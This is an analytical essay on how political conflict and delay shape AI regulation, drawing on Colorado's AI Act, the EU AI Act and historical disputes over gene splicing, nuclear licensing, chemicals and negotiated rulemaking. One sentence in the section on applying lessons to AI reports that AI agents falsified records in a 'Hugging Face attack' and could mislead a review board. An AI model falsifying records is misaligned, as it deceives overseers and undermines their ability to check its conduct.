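If the best models can do one-hour tasks when a one-year dispute begins, by the end they can do eight-hour tasks on the slower trend and 17-hour tasks on the faster one. Even the slower trend is fast compared with legislation. The two-year figures are much less reliable, because the trend may not last and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

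A fixed rule drifts when conflict delays it, meaning that its effect changes while its text stays the same. Suppose legislators draft a bill that makes developers test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack that would take an expert eight hours. The best models can only manage one-hour attacks, so the test should give plenty of warning. If the bill takes a year to pass, the models may already be able to do eight-hour attacks on the day it takes effect, and the test gives no warning. Legislators can raise the figure, but that reopens the dispute. They could instead let an agency set the test, which would keep it current, but opponents would then fight over the agency.

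Fast progress also puts more pressure on people who fear a catastrophe, because they lose more by waiting as models improve. In a war of attrition, a side concedes sooner the more it loses by waiting. Alesina and Drazen similarly note that if the poor suffer most from inflation, they may end up paying most of the cost of stopping it. The people most worried about AI may therefore accept the weakest law. A public disaster could reverse this by making delay more harmful to the companies.

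### Weakness built into the agency

Opponents who can't stop a law can still influence how officials enforce it, as Terry Moe argued in his 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of old graduate-student notes that quotes the chapter extensively, gives its main claim as "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." The winning side usually has to compromise to pass its law, and the losing side uses the compromise to weaken the agency. The losing side asks for procedures that let it present evidence, appeal and delay. It also wants politicians to be able to interfere with the agency, and the agency to justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of their consequences.

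The law's supporters also weaken it. They know that their opponents may win the next election, so they protect the agency with detailed mandates and rigid procedures that they would never choose on technical grounds. In one of Moe's examples, the federal workplace safety agency, unions insisted on awkward mechanisms to force the agency to act, and business got authority divided among several bodies. In AI, detailed mandates would also go out of date quickly.

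These weaknesses tend to last. In his later article on power, Moe observes that the many veto points in American government make it much easier to protect an agency from formal change than to create one. Weak agencies are protected too, because legislators who want to repair one need a new majority, while those who prefer it weak only have to block them.

It is hard to prove that anyone weakened an agency on purpose. A right of appeal can help a dishonest company stall, but it can also protect an honest one from a careless official. Agencies also fail to carry out AI rules for ordinary reasons, such as lack of staff. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of public records that verified implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 AI requirements for federal agencies. That figure is troubling whatever the cause, but it isn't evidence that anyone weakened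 the agencies on purpose.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 law deals with discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It would have applied to "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It would have burdened thousands of ordinary businesses as well as AI developers, so it had many more potential opponents than a frontier safety law does.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but said that it created a "complex compliance regime" and needed amendment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). He set up a working group to propose changes, while the industry campaigned against the act. Legislators returned to it in a special session in August 2025 but could agree only on a delay. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* records that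 they moved the start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI then sued in federal court to block Colorado's AI bias law, and the Justice Department also challenged it, objecting to a provision on diversity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, later joined xAI in asking the court to suspend enforcement. The court ordered him not to enforce the law or open an investigation until 14 days after it ruled on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. The order also covered any replacement the legislature passed that session.

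No court had ruled on either challenge when both houses passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by overwhelming majorities. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. Unless the court blocks it, it will take effect on 1 January 2027, more than 31 months after he signed the 2024 original, which nobody ever had to comply with.

The war of attrition model fits much of this history. The supporters had won the vote, but the start date put less pressure on their opponents than it should have, because companies lost little while it kept moving, apart from what they spent preparing to comply. The court's order made the June deadline nearly harmless. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Under the model, that is a concession. But he may have come to agree with the critics, and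 the governor, who had wanted amendments from the beginning, was not much of an opponent to them.

It is also unclear how much the lawsuits mattered. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers name both the industry's campaign and xAI's suit as reasons for the rewrite, but Polis had asked for changes well before xAI sued. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that worries about overregulation led to the committee behind the new text. It also cites the Trump administration's attempts to override state laws and the EU's agreement in May 2026 to delay its own act. The EU agreement can't have prompted the committee, because the legislature had passed the committee's proposals by mid-May.

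### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. It banned a few practices and placed duties on high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit or medical devices. It had no specific duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The European Parliament added such duties after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

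The negotiators compromised the following month. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, would also have to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A code of practice would explain how to comply. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026.

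Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants. Companies complained that the drafts went further than the act, and campaigners complained that successive drafts made assessing some risks optional. The experts published the final text in July 2025, two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

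Meta's refusal to sign the optional code did not block anything, because the act's duties are mandatory either way. In the model's terms, Meta had less to gain by holding out than a company that can stop a bill, because refusing to sign did not delay the duties.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already had safety rules, such as medical devices. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards that would translate broad duties, such as human oversight, into specific steps, but the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for them. Many national governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the act.

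In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered the duties on general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in May 2026. The omnibus moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

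There are several plausible reasons why the duties on general-purpose models held:

- The code was finished, so developers could find out what officials expected of them. Companies facing the high-risk duties had no finished standards.
- The duties had already applied for months when the Commission proposed the omnibus. Postponing a duty that has not started is easier than withdrawing one that companies already follow.
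- They cover a small number of large developers, most of them American. The high-risk duties would have covered many European manufacturers, banks and employers, and national governments listen to those.
- They may ask for less. The code lets developers define which risks they will accept, although it also asks for independent evaluators in many cases.

All four reasons point in the same direction, and a single law can't show which mattered most. The missing standards are probably the strongest reason, because they made delay acceptable even to people who supported the high-risk rules. But companies supply many of the experts who draft standards, and a company that wants the law delayed has little reason to hurry. Moe described opponents who use their share in the drafting to create weak procedures, and slow drafting would have served the same purpose. There is no good evidence that anyone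 in Europe deliberately delayed the standards. The 2026 deadline should have encouraged companies to finish them, since they would otherwise have had to comply without them. That incentive disappeared once companies expected a postponement.

### Whether delay repaired the laws

The best defence of delay is that some rules don't work and should be fixed before anyone has to obey them. Governor Polis's office said Colorado's replacement AI law resulted from "extensive, thoughtful discussion", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado rewrites its AI law before it takes effect* (2026) calls the replacement narrower and more operational. Those descriptions are fair, but a narrower law may either keep the original protections and make them clearer or cheaper to provide, or remove them.

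Some of Colorado's changes are clearly repairs. The new law covers tools that "materially influence" an important decision about a person, and it defines that phrase. It excludes spreadsheets, spell-checkers and antivirus software. If someone sues over discrimination, the court divides liability between the developer and the business that used the tool according to fault, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. The law also explicitly protects employees and job applicants, along with people from other states who apply for something in Colorado.

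It also gives people rejected with the help of such a tool an explanation within 30 days and the right to correct wrong data. They can ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply accept the tool's output. This review is required only where it is "commercially reasonable". The 2024 act had also promised explanations and appeals, so the improvements are mostly in the details.

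But the legislature removed the main preventive duties. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that companies no longer have an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature also removed the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast reported.

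Individual rights can't replace those duties. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and a screening tool selects 100 of the men and 50 of the women. Each of the 450 rejected women can read the explanation of her own result, and every explanation may look reasonable, but none of them shows that the tool selected men twice as often. The employer could see this by comparing all the results, which is the kind of check that an impact assessment encourages. General discrimination law still applies, but a victim first has to suspect that something is wrong.

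The enforcement provisions look like the ones Moe described. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The grace period helps businesses that make honest mistakes, but it also lets a business wait for a warning before it complies. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a duty that officials enforce from a right that the affected person can invoke. A Colorado applicant can ask for a review, but if the company ignores her, she can't sue under this law. Moe's theory only partly explains these provisions, because the 2024 act had also left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

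Colorado's rewrite improved the law's scope with clearer definitions but weakened prevention by dropping impact assessments. The legislature could have clarified the definitions and kept the assessments. Perhaps the assessments would have cost small businesses more than they were worth, but no one knows, because the original law never took effect. Legislators could have required assessments from only the largest companies at first and looked at the results.

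The EU's postponement is easier to defend as a repair because it delays the high-risk duties without repealing them, and making companies comply without agreed technical standards would have been expensive and arbitrary. The omnibus also adds a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The length of the delay is harder to justify. The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk duties when the standards were ready, or on a set date at the latest. The final law has fixed dates instead, which help companies plan. But if the standards bodies finish early, people will still wait until December 2027 for protection that companies could already provide. That is more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the act, and 16 months after the original date. On the slower trend in the table above,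 AI task length doubles four times in 16 months. By December 2027, hiring software that ranked CVs in 2021 may be an agent that runs most of the recruitment, and the standards will have to cover it.

Legislators who hear that a law is unworkable can't easily tell whether the critic wants a better law or none. They can ask which changes would make the law acceptable, adopt those changes, and see whether the opposition stops. Colorado made far-reaching changes, but Davis Wright Tremaine reported that xAI had still signalled it would seek an injunction against the replacement. xAI may sincerely believe the new law is unlawful too, but a company that expects to do better with no law would behave the same way.

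## What earlier disputes over risky technologies produced

Colorado's original AI Act never took effect, so nobody can compare its results with those of the law that replaced it. Disputes over genetic engineering, nuclear power and chemicals are old enough that we can see what became of the rules. American agencies have also tried letting stakeholders draft rules together, which allows a more direct comparison of conflict and agreement.

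### Gene splicing in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to stop certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They argued a good deal, but most agreed to go ahead, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biological research, based its June 1976 guidelines on that agreement.

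The scientists acted before anyone was hurt and before any law required it. But nearly all of them worked in the field, and they mostly considered laboratory accidents, leaving out subjects such as biological weapons. The guidelines also applied only to researchers with NIH funding.

The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began over Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time, reports that the city council held two hearings before overflowing audiences, on 23 June and 7 July 1976. Biologists spoke on both sides. Ruth Hubbard, a Harvard professor, said she was "frankly terrified", according to Gizmodo. Mayor Alfred Vellucci hoped for a two-year moratorium, *From Controversy to Cure* reports, but the council voted 5–4 for three months. The moratorium covered only experiments the NIH considered more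 dangerous. The city later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

The council also created a review board of residents to consider whether the research might harm public health. The City of Cambridge listed nine members, including a former councillor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. Cambridge Day counts seven and says that none had experience in biology research. The board met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides.

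In December the board unanimously recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The council agreed in February 1977. It passed 14 of 17 proposed amendments, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, including all eight from the board. The final vote was unanimous. Even Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, supported the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

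The ordinance adopted by the Cambridge City Council (1977) required every institution doing this research to write a manual of its safety procedures, submit it to a new city committee and train all laboratory staff. It clearly improved on the guidelines by two of the six criteria for a better rule, enforceability and information. It was more enforceable because it also covered laboratories without NIH money, and it provided more information because the city could now see each institution's procedures.

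The Cambridge ordinance has also lasted. The version in the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (1993) keeps the city committee and takes its definitions from the federal guidelines. If those definitions change, the city's health commissioner has 60 days to act before the change counts as approved, so the council doesn't have to pass a new ordinance each time the science advances. During final negotiations, California's SB 53 lost a comparable power to update its definitions.

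It is much harder to say whether the ordinance protected anyone. The feared epidemics never came, in Cambridge or in cities with no such rule, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s. A critic could fairly say that the city spent months guarding against a small danger. The controversy also drove Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist who later developed important methods for isolating genes, to move his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York.

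The local industry survived the dispute. In November 1980 the council revived the board, dormant since 1977, to study commercial manufacturing with recombinant DNA, as McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*. The city extended its rules to companies the next year, and Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, soon opened there. The area around MIT is now one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. The ordinance may deserve some of the credit, as its admirers often say, because companies knew what the city expected of them, but Harvard, MIT and a supply of old factory buildings would have attracted companies anyway.

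Most of the Cambridge rule's content came from the agreement at Asilomar. The board's members could not have worked out containment levels for bacteria, so they sensibly adopted the NIH's. Because of the public dispute, those precautions became legally binding and someone outside the laboratories was put in charge of checking them. It also helped that the quarrelling scientists had to persuade a group of residents rather than each other, and that the residents had four months to listen.

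### Nuclear licensing hearings

American nuclear plants needed a construction permit and then an operating licence. Opponents could join the hearings as intervenors, with the right to present evidence and question witnesses. Few other American procedures have come as close to the contest between advocates that Dewatripont and Tirole describe.

In their 1974 book *Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, the political scientist Steven Ebbin and the physicist Raphael Kasper studied how well public hearings on nuclear plants worked. According to Duffey's review, they interviewed more than 100 people concerned with plant regulation and spent 48 days at hearings. They thought the hearings gave citizens little real chance to influence a decision. By the time a hearing opened, the utility and the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission had usually settled their differences over the plant,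 and both then defended it.

The study closely examines the hearings of the early 1970s, but it has no comparison group of similar plants that nobody opposed. Duffey also notes that most members of the study's advisory committee had environmental connections. That might have made the researchers more sympathetic to the intervenors, but it hardly explains why they found the intervenors so ineffective.

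Intervenors won some changes. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the utility agreed in 1971 to add cooling towers and cut radioactive releases, and the opponents dropped their objections. The plant was nearly ready to run, so every month without a licence cost the utility money. That gave the opponents bargaining power regardless of the technical merits of their case.

Their most important gain came from a national hearing on emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to stop a reactor's core from melting if it loses its water. In 1972 and 1973 the Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups questioned the commission's witnesses at length. The questioning revealed that some of the government's own experts doubted the official safety calculations, which the public would probably not have learned otherwise. The commission then tightened its requirements. Among other changes, it lowered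 the maximum temperature that the metal around the fuel could reach in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. The opponents thought the new requirements were still far too weak.

Intervening in a complicated case could cost more than $100,000 in lawyers' fees and another $40,000 or $50,000 for expert witnesses, at 1970s prices, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings*. A utility could afford this much more easily than a residents' group. Some federal agencies began helping poorer groups pay, which deals more directly than a right to speak does with the problem that one side can search for more evidence than the other.

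It is harder to measure how much delay the intervenors caused. Power plants took longer to build during the 1970s, but regulators were also adding requirements, utilities were changing their designs, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. A utility facing weak demand has less reason to hurry and may be glad to blame the intervenors. Opponents who wanted no plant at all also gained from delay, just as a company that wants no AI law gains when a bill stalls.

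The government tried to reduce the delay by changing when and how people could object. In the late 1970s the Carter administration proposed approving sites before utilities applied to build on them. Environmental Law Reporter's *Facilitating the Nuclear Alternative* explains that this would have settled local objections before they could hold up construction, and that each approval would have lasted ten years. In 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, replaced trial-like hearings with more informal ones. A federal appeals court allowed this but said parties could still challenge unfair procedures case by case, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group that brought one of the lawsuits.

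Early site approval is a reasonable way to handle objections to a location, which people can raise before construction starts, but a poor way to handle safety problems that engineers discover later. The hearings also did not reveal the combination of a stuck valve and confused operators that partly melted a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979. That accident and the public's reaction changed regulation more than any single licensing hearing had. Cohen and Lichter's *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak* describes much closer government oversight as public opinion turned against nuclear power, but because of the accident, it is impossible to tell how much of that change opponents caused.

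### Chemicals in four countries

Another way to judge adversarial procedure is to compare countries. *Controlling Chemicals* (1985), by Brickman, Jasanoff and Ilgen, does this for the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. American regulators held open proceedings, published long technical justifications and often ended up in court. European officials mostly reached decisions with industry, scientific advisers and sometimes unions, with much less public argument.

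Brickman and colleagues found that, despite these differences, the four countries controlled chemicals about equally strictly overall. The public learned far more about the risks and the reasons for each decision under the American system, but that system cost more and took a great deal of effort.

Some American rules were stricter than Europe's, and others were weaker. In 1974 American regulators limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas that causes liver cancer, to an average of one part per million over eight hours. The European Community's 1978 limit was three parts per million averaged over a year. But Europe was stricter about new chemicals. A 1979 directive made companies test most new substances before selling them, while a 1976 American law only required companies to notify the government and submit any data they already had.

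The comparison doesn't show that conflict was useless. The four countries were not independent experiments, since chemical companies sold in all of them and regulators read one another's work. A European official could quietly adopt a limit using evidence that an American lawsuit had made public. If that happened often, American conflict also improved European rules, and comparing how strict each country's rules were would not reveal it. Four countries is also a small sample, and they differed in their courts, parties and unions as well as in their procedures.

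A rule made in an adversarial system may not last, because companies as well as campaigners have a chance to overturn it. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos, but an appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. The European Union later banned asbestos almost completely.

### Rules that the parties draft together

Comparing conflict and agreement within one country, and preferably one agency, would be fairer. Negotiated rule-making allows this. The agency sets up a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff to try to agree on a draft rule. If the committee succeeds, the agency usually proposes that draft, takes public comments and issues a final rule. Congress endorsed the procedure in 1990, mainly because supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

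In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested both promises. He found that federal agencies finished only 35 negotiated rules from 1983 to 1996, less than 0.1% of their final rules. The EPA issued 12 of them, more than any other agency, so he compared those 12 with other EPA rules.

| Measure | Negotiated EPA rules | Other EPA rules used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, finished rules | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
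| Average time with three unfinished rules added | At least 1,129 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time, finished rules | 777 days | 872 days |
| Share challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% of all rules, 35% of significant ones |

Coglianese found that 12 negotiated EPA rules took an average of about 2.8 years, compared with about 3.0 years for ordinary rules. An earlier study had reported a saving of 11 months, but it included only four negotiated rules. Even the three-month saving may come from how Coglianese measured time. He counted from the EPA's announcement of a negotiation, which left out the preparatory work. For the four rules in the earlier study, the average time based on the agency's internal files was 131 days longer than the average by his method. Adding 131 days to the average for all 12 negotiated rules would make them slower than ordinary rules.

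Officials had claimed that negotiation reduced the share of EPA rules challenged in court from 80% to 20%. Coglianese traced the 80% figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis supporting it. His own figures for the share challenged cover all EPA rules from 1987 to 1991 and significant rules under two major environmental laws from 1980 to 1991.

His evidence is much stronger against the claimed benefit than for the idea that negotiation causes lawsuits. If the true litigation rate for negotiated rules were 35%, the same as for significant rules generally, six or more of 12 rules would still end up in court about 21% of the time by chance. If the true rate were 20%, as supporters claimed, this would happen only about 2% of the time.

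The individual cases explain why agreement so often failed to prevent lawsuits. In 1991 a coal-fired power station and environmental groups agreed to cut the pollution that obscured views of the Grand Canyon. They chose a 90% cut averaged over a year, where the EPA had proposed 70% averaged over 30 days. President George H. W. Bush celebrated the deal at the canyon. Five irrigation districts that bought the station's electricity, and had not taken part, then sued because they expected higher bills. The court upheld the rule. (This negotiation did not formally use the 1990 law, so it is not one of the 12.)

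A rule on cleaner petrol was less successful. The American Petroleum Institute sued within ten days of the final rule, even though its representatives had helped negotiate the agreement and one trade publication had called it nearly "litigation-proof". A group of tanker-truck companies that had no seat on the committee also sued, because the rule made them liable for fuel that failed the standards. Drivers later complained of headaches from an additive in the new petrol, and the additive turned up in groundwater. Venezuela and Brazil successfully challenged another part of the rule at the World Trade Organization.

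Negotiators can also reach agreements that harm the interests of people who are absent. In talks over coatings for wood furniture, environmental groups worried that manufacturers might switch to other dangerous chemicals. The committee therefore listed some chemicals as "of potential concern", which had little effect on the furniture makers because they didn't use them. The trade associations of companies that made such chemicals had not taken part in the talks, and they sued.

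### The replies to Coglianese

Philip Harter, who had done the most to make negotiated rule-making a working procedure, objected that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a finished one. He calculated that negotiation shortened rule-making by about 32%. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports that he also said none of the negotiated rules challenged in court matched what the committee had agreed. If so, the EPA caused the lawsuits by departing from the agreements.

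That doesn't fit every case. The wood-coatings lawsuit was about a list that the committee had agreed to include. But *The Role of Courts in Regulatory Negotiation* (Harter, 1986) gives at least one good example. Aviation regulators had repeatedly failed to update a rule on pilots' rest that had generated more than 1,000 pages of interpretation. Negotiators produced a replacement, and nobody challenged it in court.

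Agencies may also have chosen to negotiate their most contentious rules, which would have attracted lawsuits anyway. *Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) raises this possibility, although Schuck is not a neutral judge because he proposed a form of regulatory bargaining in 1979. Coglianese saw no sign that the EPA's negotiated rules had been likely to take longer than others. Agencies could even have favoured easier rules, since the 1990 law requires them to consider whether few interests are involved and whether agreement is likely.

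Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin thought that time and lawsuits were the wrong things to measure. They interviewed more than 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations and later compared negotiated rules with conventional ones. People who had negotiated reported learning more, thought the rules were better and were more satisfied with them than people involved in conventional rulemaking. When asked where they had learned things, they mentioned other participants nearly four times as often as the EPA. This is the best evidence here that agreement can bring out information at least as well as conflict does.

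Negotiation didn't bring out all the relevant information. When participants said information was missing, 31% of the reasons they gave were that someone had it but did not share it. An EPA official told Coglianese that in one negotiation he knew the chemical industry was overlooking a problem with compressors. The industry later raised the problem in a lawsuit. Access to information also remained uneven. Business representatives said in 70% of their answers on the subject that they had all the information they needed, while no environmental representative said so.

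These interviews measure how participants felt. Their feelings matter because people may obey a rule more willingly if they helped to write it, but a committee can be satisfied with a rule that protects the public badly. The sample also leaned towards success. Seven of the eight negotiations had reached agreement, and the researchers left out a bitterly contested one on protecting farm workers from pesticides because they had trouble locating participants.

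Participants in negotiations also spent nearly twice as much, relative to their resources, as those in ordinary rule-making. Freeman and Langbein thought this burden on small groups had not given richer groups undue influence. But Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, found inequality under both procedures and concluded that negotiated rules might have more unequal outcomes.

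The law professor William Funk raised a more basic objection after studying negotiations over wood-burning stoves. He argued that the parties had used scientific data as bargaining chips and that the EPA had then presented their compromise as its own reasoned decision. Schuck and Kochevar reply that the public can still comment and sue. By then, however, the groups best able to criticise a rule may already have agreed to it. Morriss notes that a successful negotiation can eliminate the public debate over a regulation's substance. Supporters see this as a saving, but mistakes that the debate would have exposed may go unnoticed.

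Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that Harter had given no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better than conventional ones. Coglianese was right that nobody had measured whether they were better. But he hadn't shown that they were worse either, since lawsuits don't prove a rule is bad when a company may sue over a good rule it dislikes.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

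The four histories don't support a general preference for conflict or for agreement. Specialists who agreed with one another wrote most of the precautions that Cambridge adopted, but a public dispute made them binding there. Hostile questioning exposed doubts about reactor cooling, yet European officials controlled chemicals about as strictly as American officials did, with far less hostility. Negotiators often settled their own differences and then faced objections from people they had left out. The studies measure strictness, lawsuits, time and satisfaction. These are weaker evidence than the number of people a rule protected, which none of the studies measures directly. The California expert report drew its historical lessons mainly from industries that had hidden known harms, and the four histories here add the harder problem of harms that nobody has yet established.

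AI also changes much faster than these technologies did. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every four months, which is how long the Cambridge board deliberated. An average negotiated EPA rule took 1,013 days. If the doubling continued, the tasks would become more than 300 times longer in that time. The Cambridge moratorium helped because it stopped the riskier experiments while the board worked. As of 2026, no regulator had stopped the leading AI developers in this way, and when Anthropic postponed training its next model, its rivals were free to continue.

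There are only a few frontier AI developers, which might make negotiation easier, since a regulator could meet with all the leading American ones at once. Schuck and Kochevar think negotiation works best when an agency can easily identify the parties, when they are likely to make concessions, and when ordinary rule-making has become stuck. But a catastrophe would hurt nearly everyone, and no committee can represent all those people as well as a company represents itself. The developers would also supply most of the evidence. Hubbard and the other dissenting biologists could assess gene splicing from published science, whereas much of the evidence about AI models is private.

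The dangers of AI may also be invisible until they cause serious harm. This was partly true of gene splicing, but biologists could test weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, and a result from 1977 was still informative in 1978. A safe result for one AI model is much weaker evidence about a more capable model released a few months later. AI agents could also falsify records, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, and mislead a review board even after it had spent four months hearing both sides.

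## When conflict helps and when it harms

The dispute over gene splicing in Cambridge ended with an ordinance that the whole council supported, but Colorado's AI Act was repealed after a dispute, before it took effect. *Can policy conflict be productive?* (Schröder and Wolf, 2026) reviewed 85 empirical studies of policy conflict from 2000 to 2024. Researchers had linked conflict to learning, innovation and wider participation, but also to lost trust, polarisation and delay.

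Conflicts tended to go well where opponents built trust, talked and shared information, and where institutions were flexible. They tended to go badly where people excluded or demonised their opponents, or avoided conflict. Causes are hard to tell from effects here, because trust may help opponents reach a settlement, but opponents also trust each other more after they settle.

Older theories suggest four things to look at in an AI dispute before its outcome is known: whether the parties can compromise, how hard they are fighting, what they are fighting about, and whether each side accepts the other's right to take part.

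### Disputes over more or less

In his 1994 essay *Social Conflicts as Pillars of Democratic Market Society*, the economist Albert Hirschman complained that writers who praised conflict, including himself, had enjoyed the paradox too much to ask when it was true. He was responding to Marcel Gauchet and Helmut Dubiel, who argued that democracies can hold together without shared values because coping with repeated conflicts creates the necessary ties.

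Hirschman thought this was right about one kind of conflict. When classes, industries or regions argue over their shares of a country's income, they are arguing about how much each should get. If a union asks for a 10% rise and the employer offers 2%, they can settle on 6% and argue again next year. Both sides know the settlement is temporary, and they get practice at compromising. He thought Western countries came closest to this pattern during the three decades of growth after the Second World War. Disputes over religion, language or abortion are mostly either-or, and they are much harder to settle halfway.

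A dispute over mandatory safety audits is a more-or-less dispute, because legislators can bargain over how often the audits happen, when they start, which companies need them and how large the fines are. California's negotiators dropped audits in 2025, but supporters had another chance in Illinois the next year and won. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which included audits, but endorsed the audit requirement in Illinois. That looks like the habit of settlement Hirschman described, though AI had also become more capable in the meantime.

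Hirschman wrote that either-or disputes usually have negotiable parts. Whether to ban the use of AI models to build their successors looks like an either-or dispute, but Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period would let legislators negotiate over the number of days. Hirschman also wrote that disputes over money often have parts that money can't settle. Latin American strikers, for example, said they were fighting for respect as well as wages.

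Half a pay rise is still worth having, but a compromise on a safety measure may leave no protection at all. Suppose evaluators need 80 days to find a dangerous flaw in a new model. Safety groups ask for an 80-day wait before release, developers ask for none, and they settle on 40 days. The developers bear half the delay, but the evaluators don't find the flaw.

Learning from repeated settlements also requires surviving each round. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead remarked that the great advances in civilisation nearly wreck the societies in which they occur. Hirschman replied that people had learned from the twentieth century not to count on such narrow escapes, because a greater danger does not bring a greater chance of rescue. Stakeholders can repair a bad bargain over incident reports the next year, but one over how to contain a self-improving system may leave nobody able to repair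 it, if those who fear that outcome are right.

Hirschman also doubted that anyone could sort conflicts reliably in advance. Soviet analysts in the 1950s held that capitalism suffered from "antagonistic" economic contradictions that needed a revolution, while socialism had milder ones, but the capitalist countries outlasted the Soviet Union. He suspected that "either-or" was partly a convenient label for problems too new for anyone to know how to manage, which describes the dispute over self-improving AI quite well.

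People can misjudge in either direction whether bargaining can settle a conflict. In the nineteenth century, many saw the conflict between workers and employers as another religious war and proposed to abolish one of the sides. Later generations, used to bargaining, underestimated the hatreds in Yugoslavia. Legislators who have successfully bargained over audits could likewise underestimate how hard it is to bargain with people who believe that advanced AI will kill them.

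### How hard the sides fight

In the late 1980s the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith began to develop the advocacy coalition framework, which explains policy change over a decade or more. An advocacy coalition consists of people from different organisations who share beliefs about a policy and act together over years. A single coalition can include legislators, campaigners, researchers and journalists.

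The framework sorts a coalition's beliefs by how firmly its members hold them. The firmest are general values, such as how much danger to accept for the sake of progress. Next come positions on the policy as a whole, such as whether governments should bind AI developers. The least firm are beliefs about details, such as which test an auditor should run. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) note that the framework assumes people have a limited ability to reason and filter what they learn. Members will therefore drop a belief about a test much sooner than a belief about government.

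Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith predicted that opponents would learn most from each other at an intermediate level of conflict. With little conflict, nobody has much reason to collect evidence or check the other side's. With too much, each side feels its basic beliefs are under attack and dismisses whatever its opponents produce. They added that both sides need the technical resources to argue about the evidence, and that the argument should take place in a forum that follows professional norms and is prestigious enough that experts from both sides feel obliged to attend.

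The prediction is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *The conditions for policy-oriented learning*, a paper on Finnish climate policy by Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila, points out that few empirical studies show how and when such learning happens, and that many studies conclude that people seldom change their beliefs. *Learning About Learning in Contested Policy Contexts*, by Gerlak, Heikkila and Weible, says that the framework's research on learning has stagnated. Weible is one of the framework's leading researchers, so this criticism comes from within the field.

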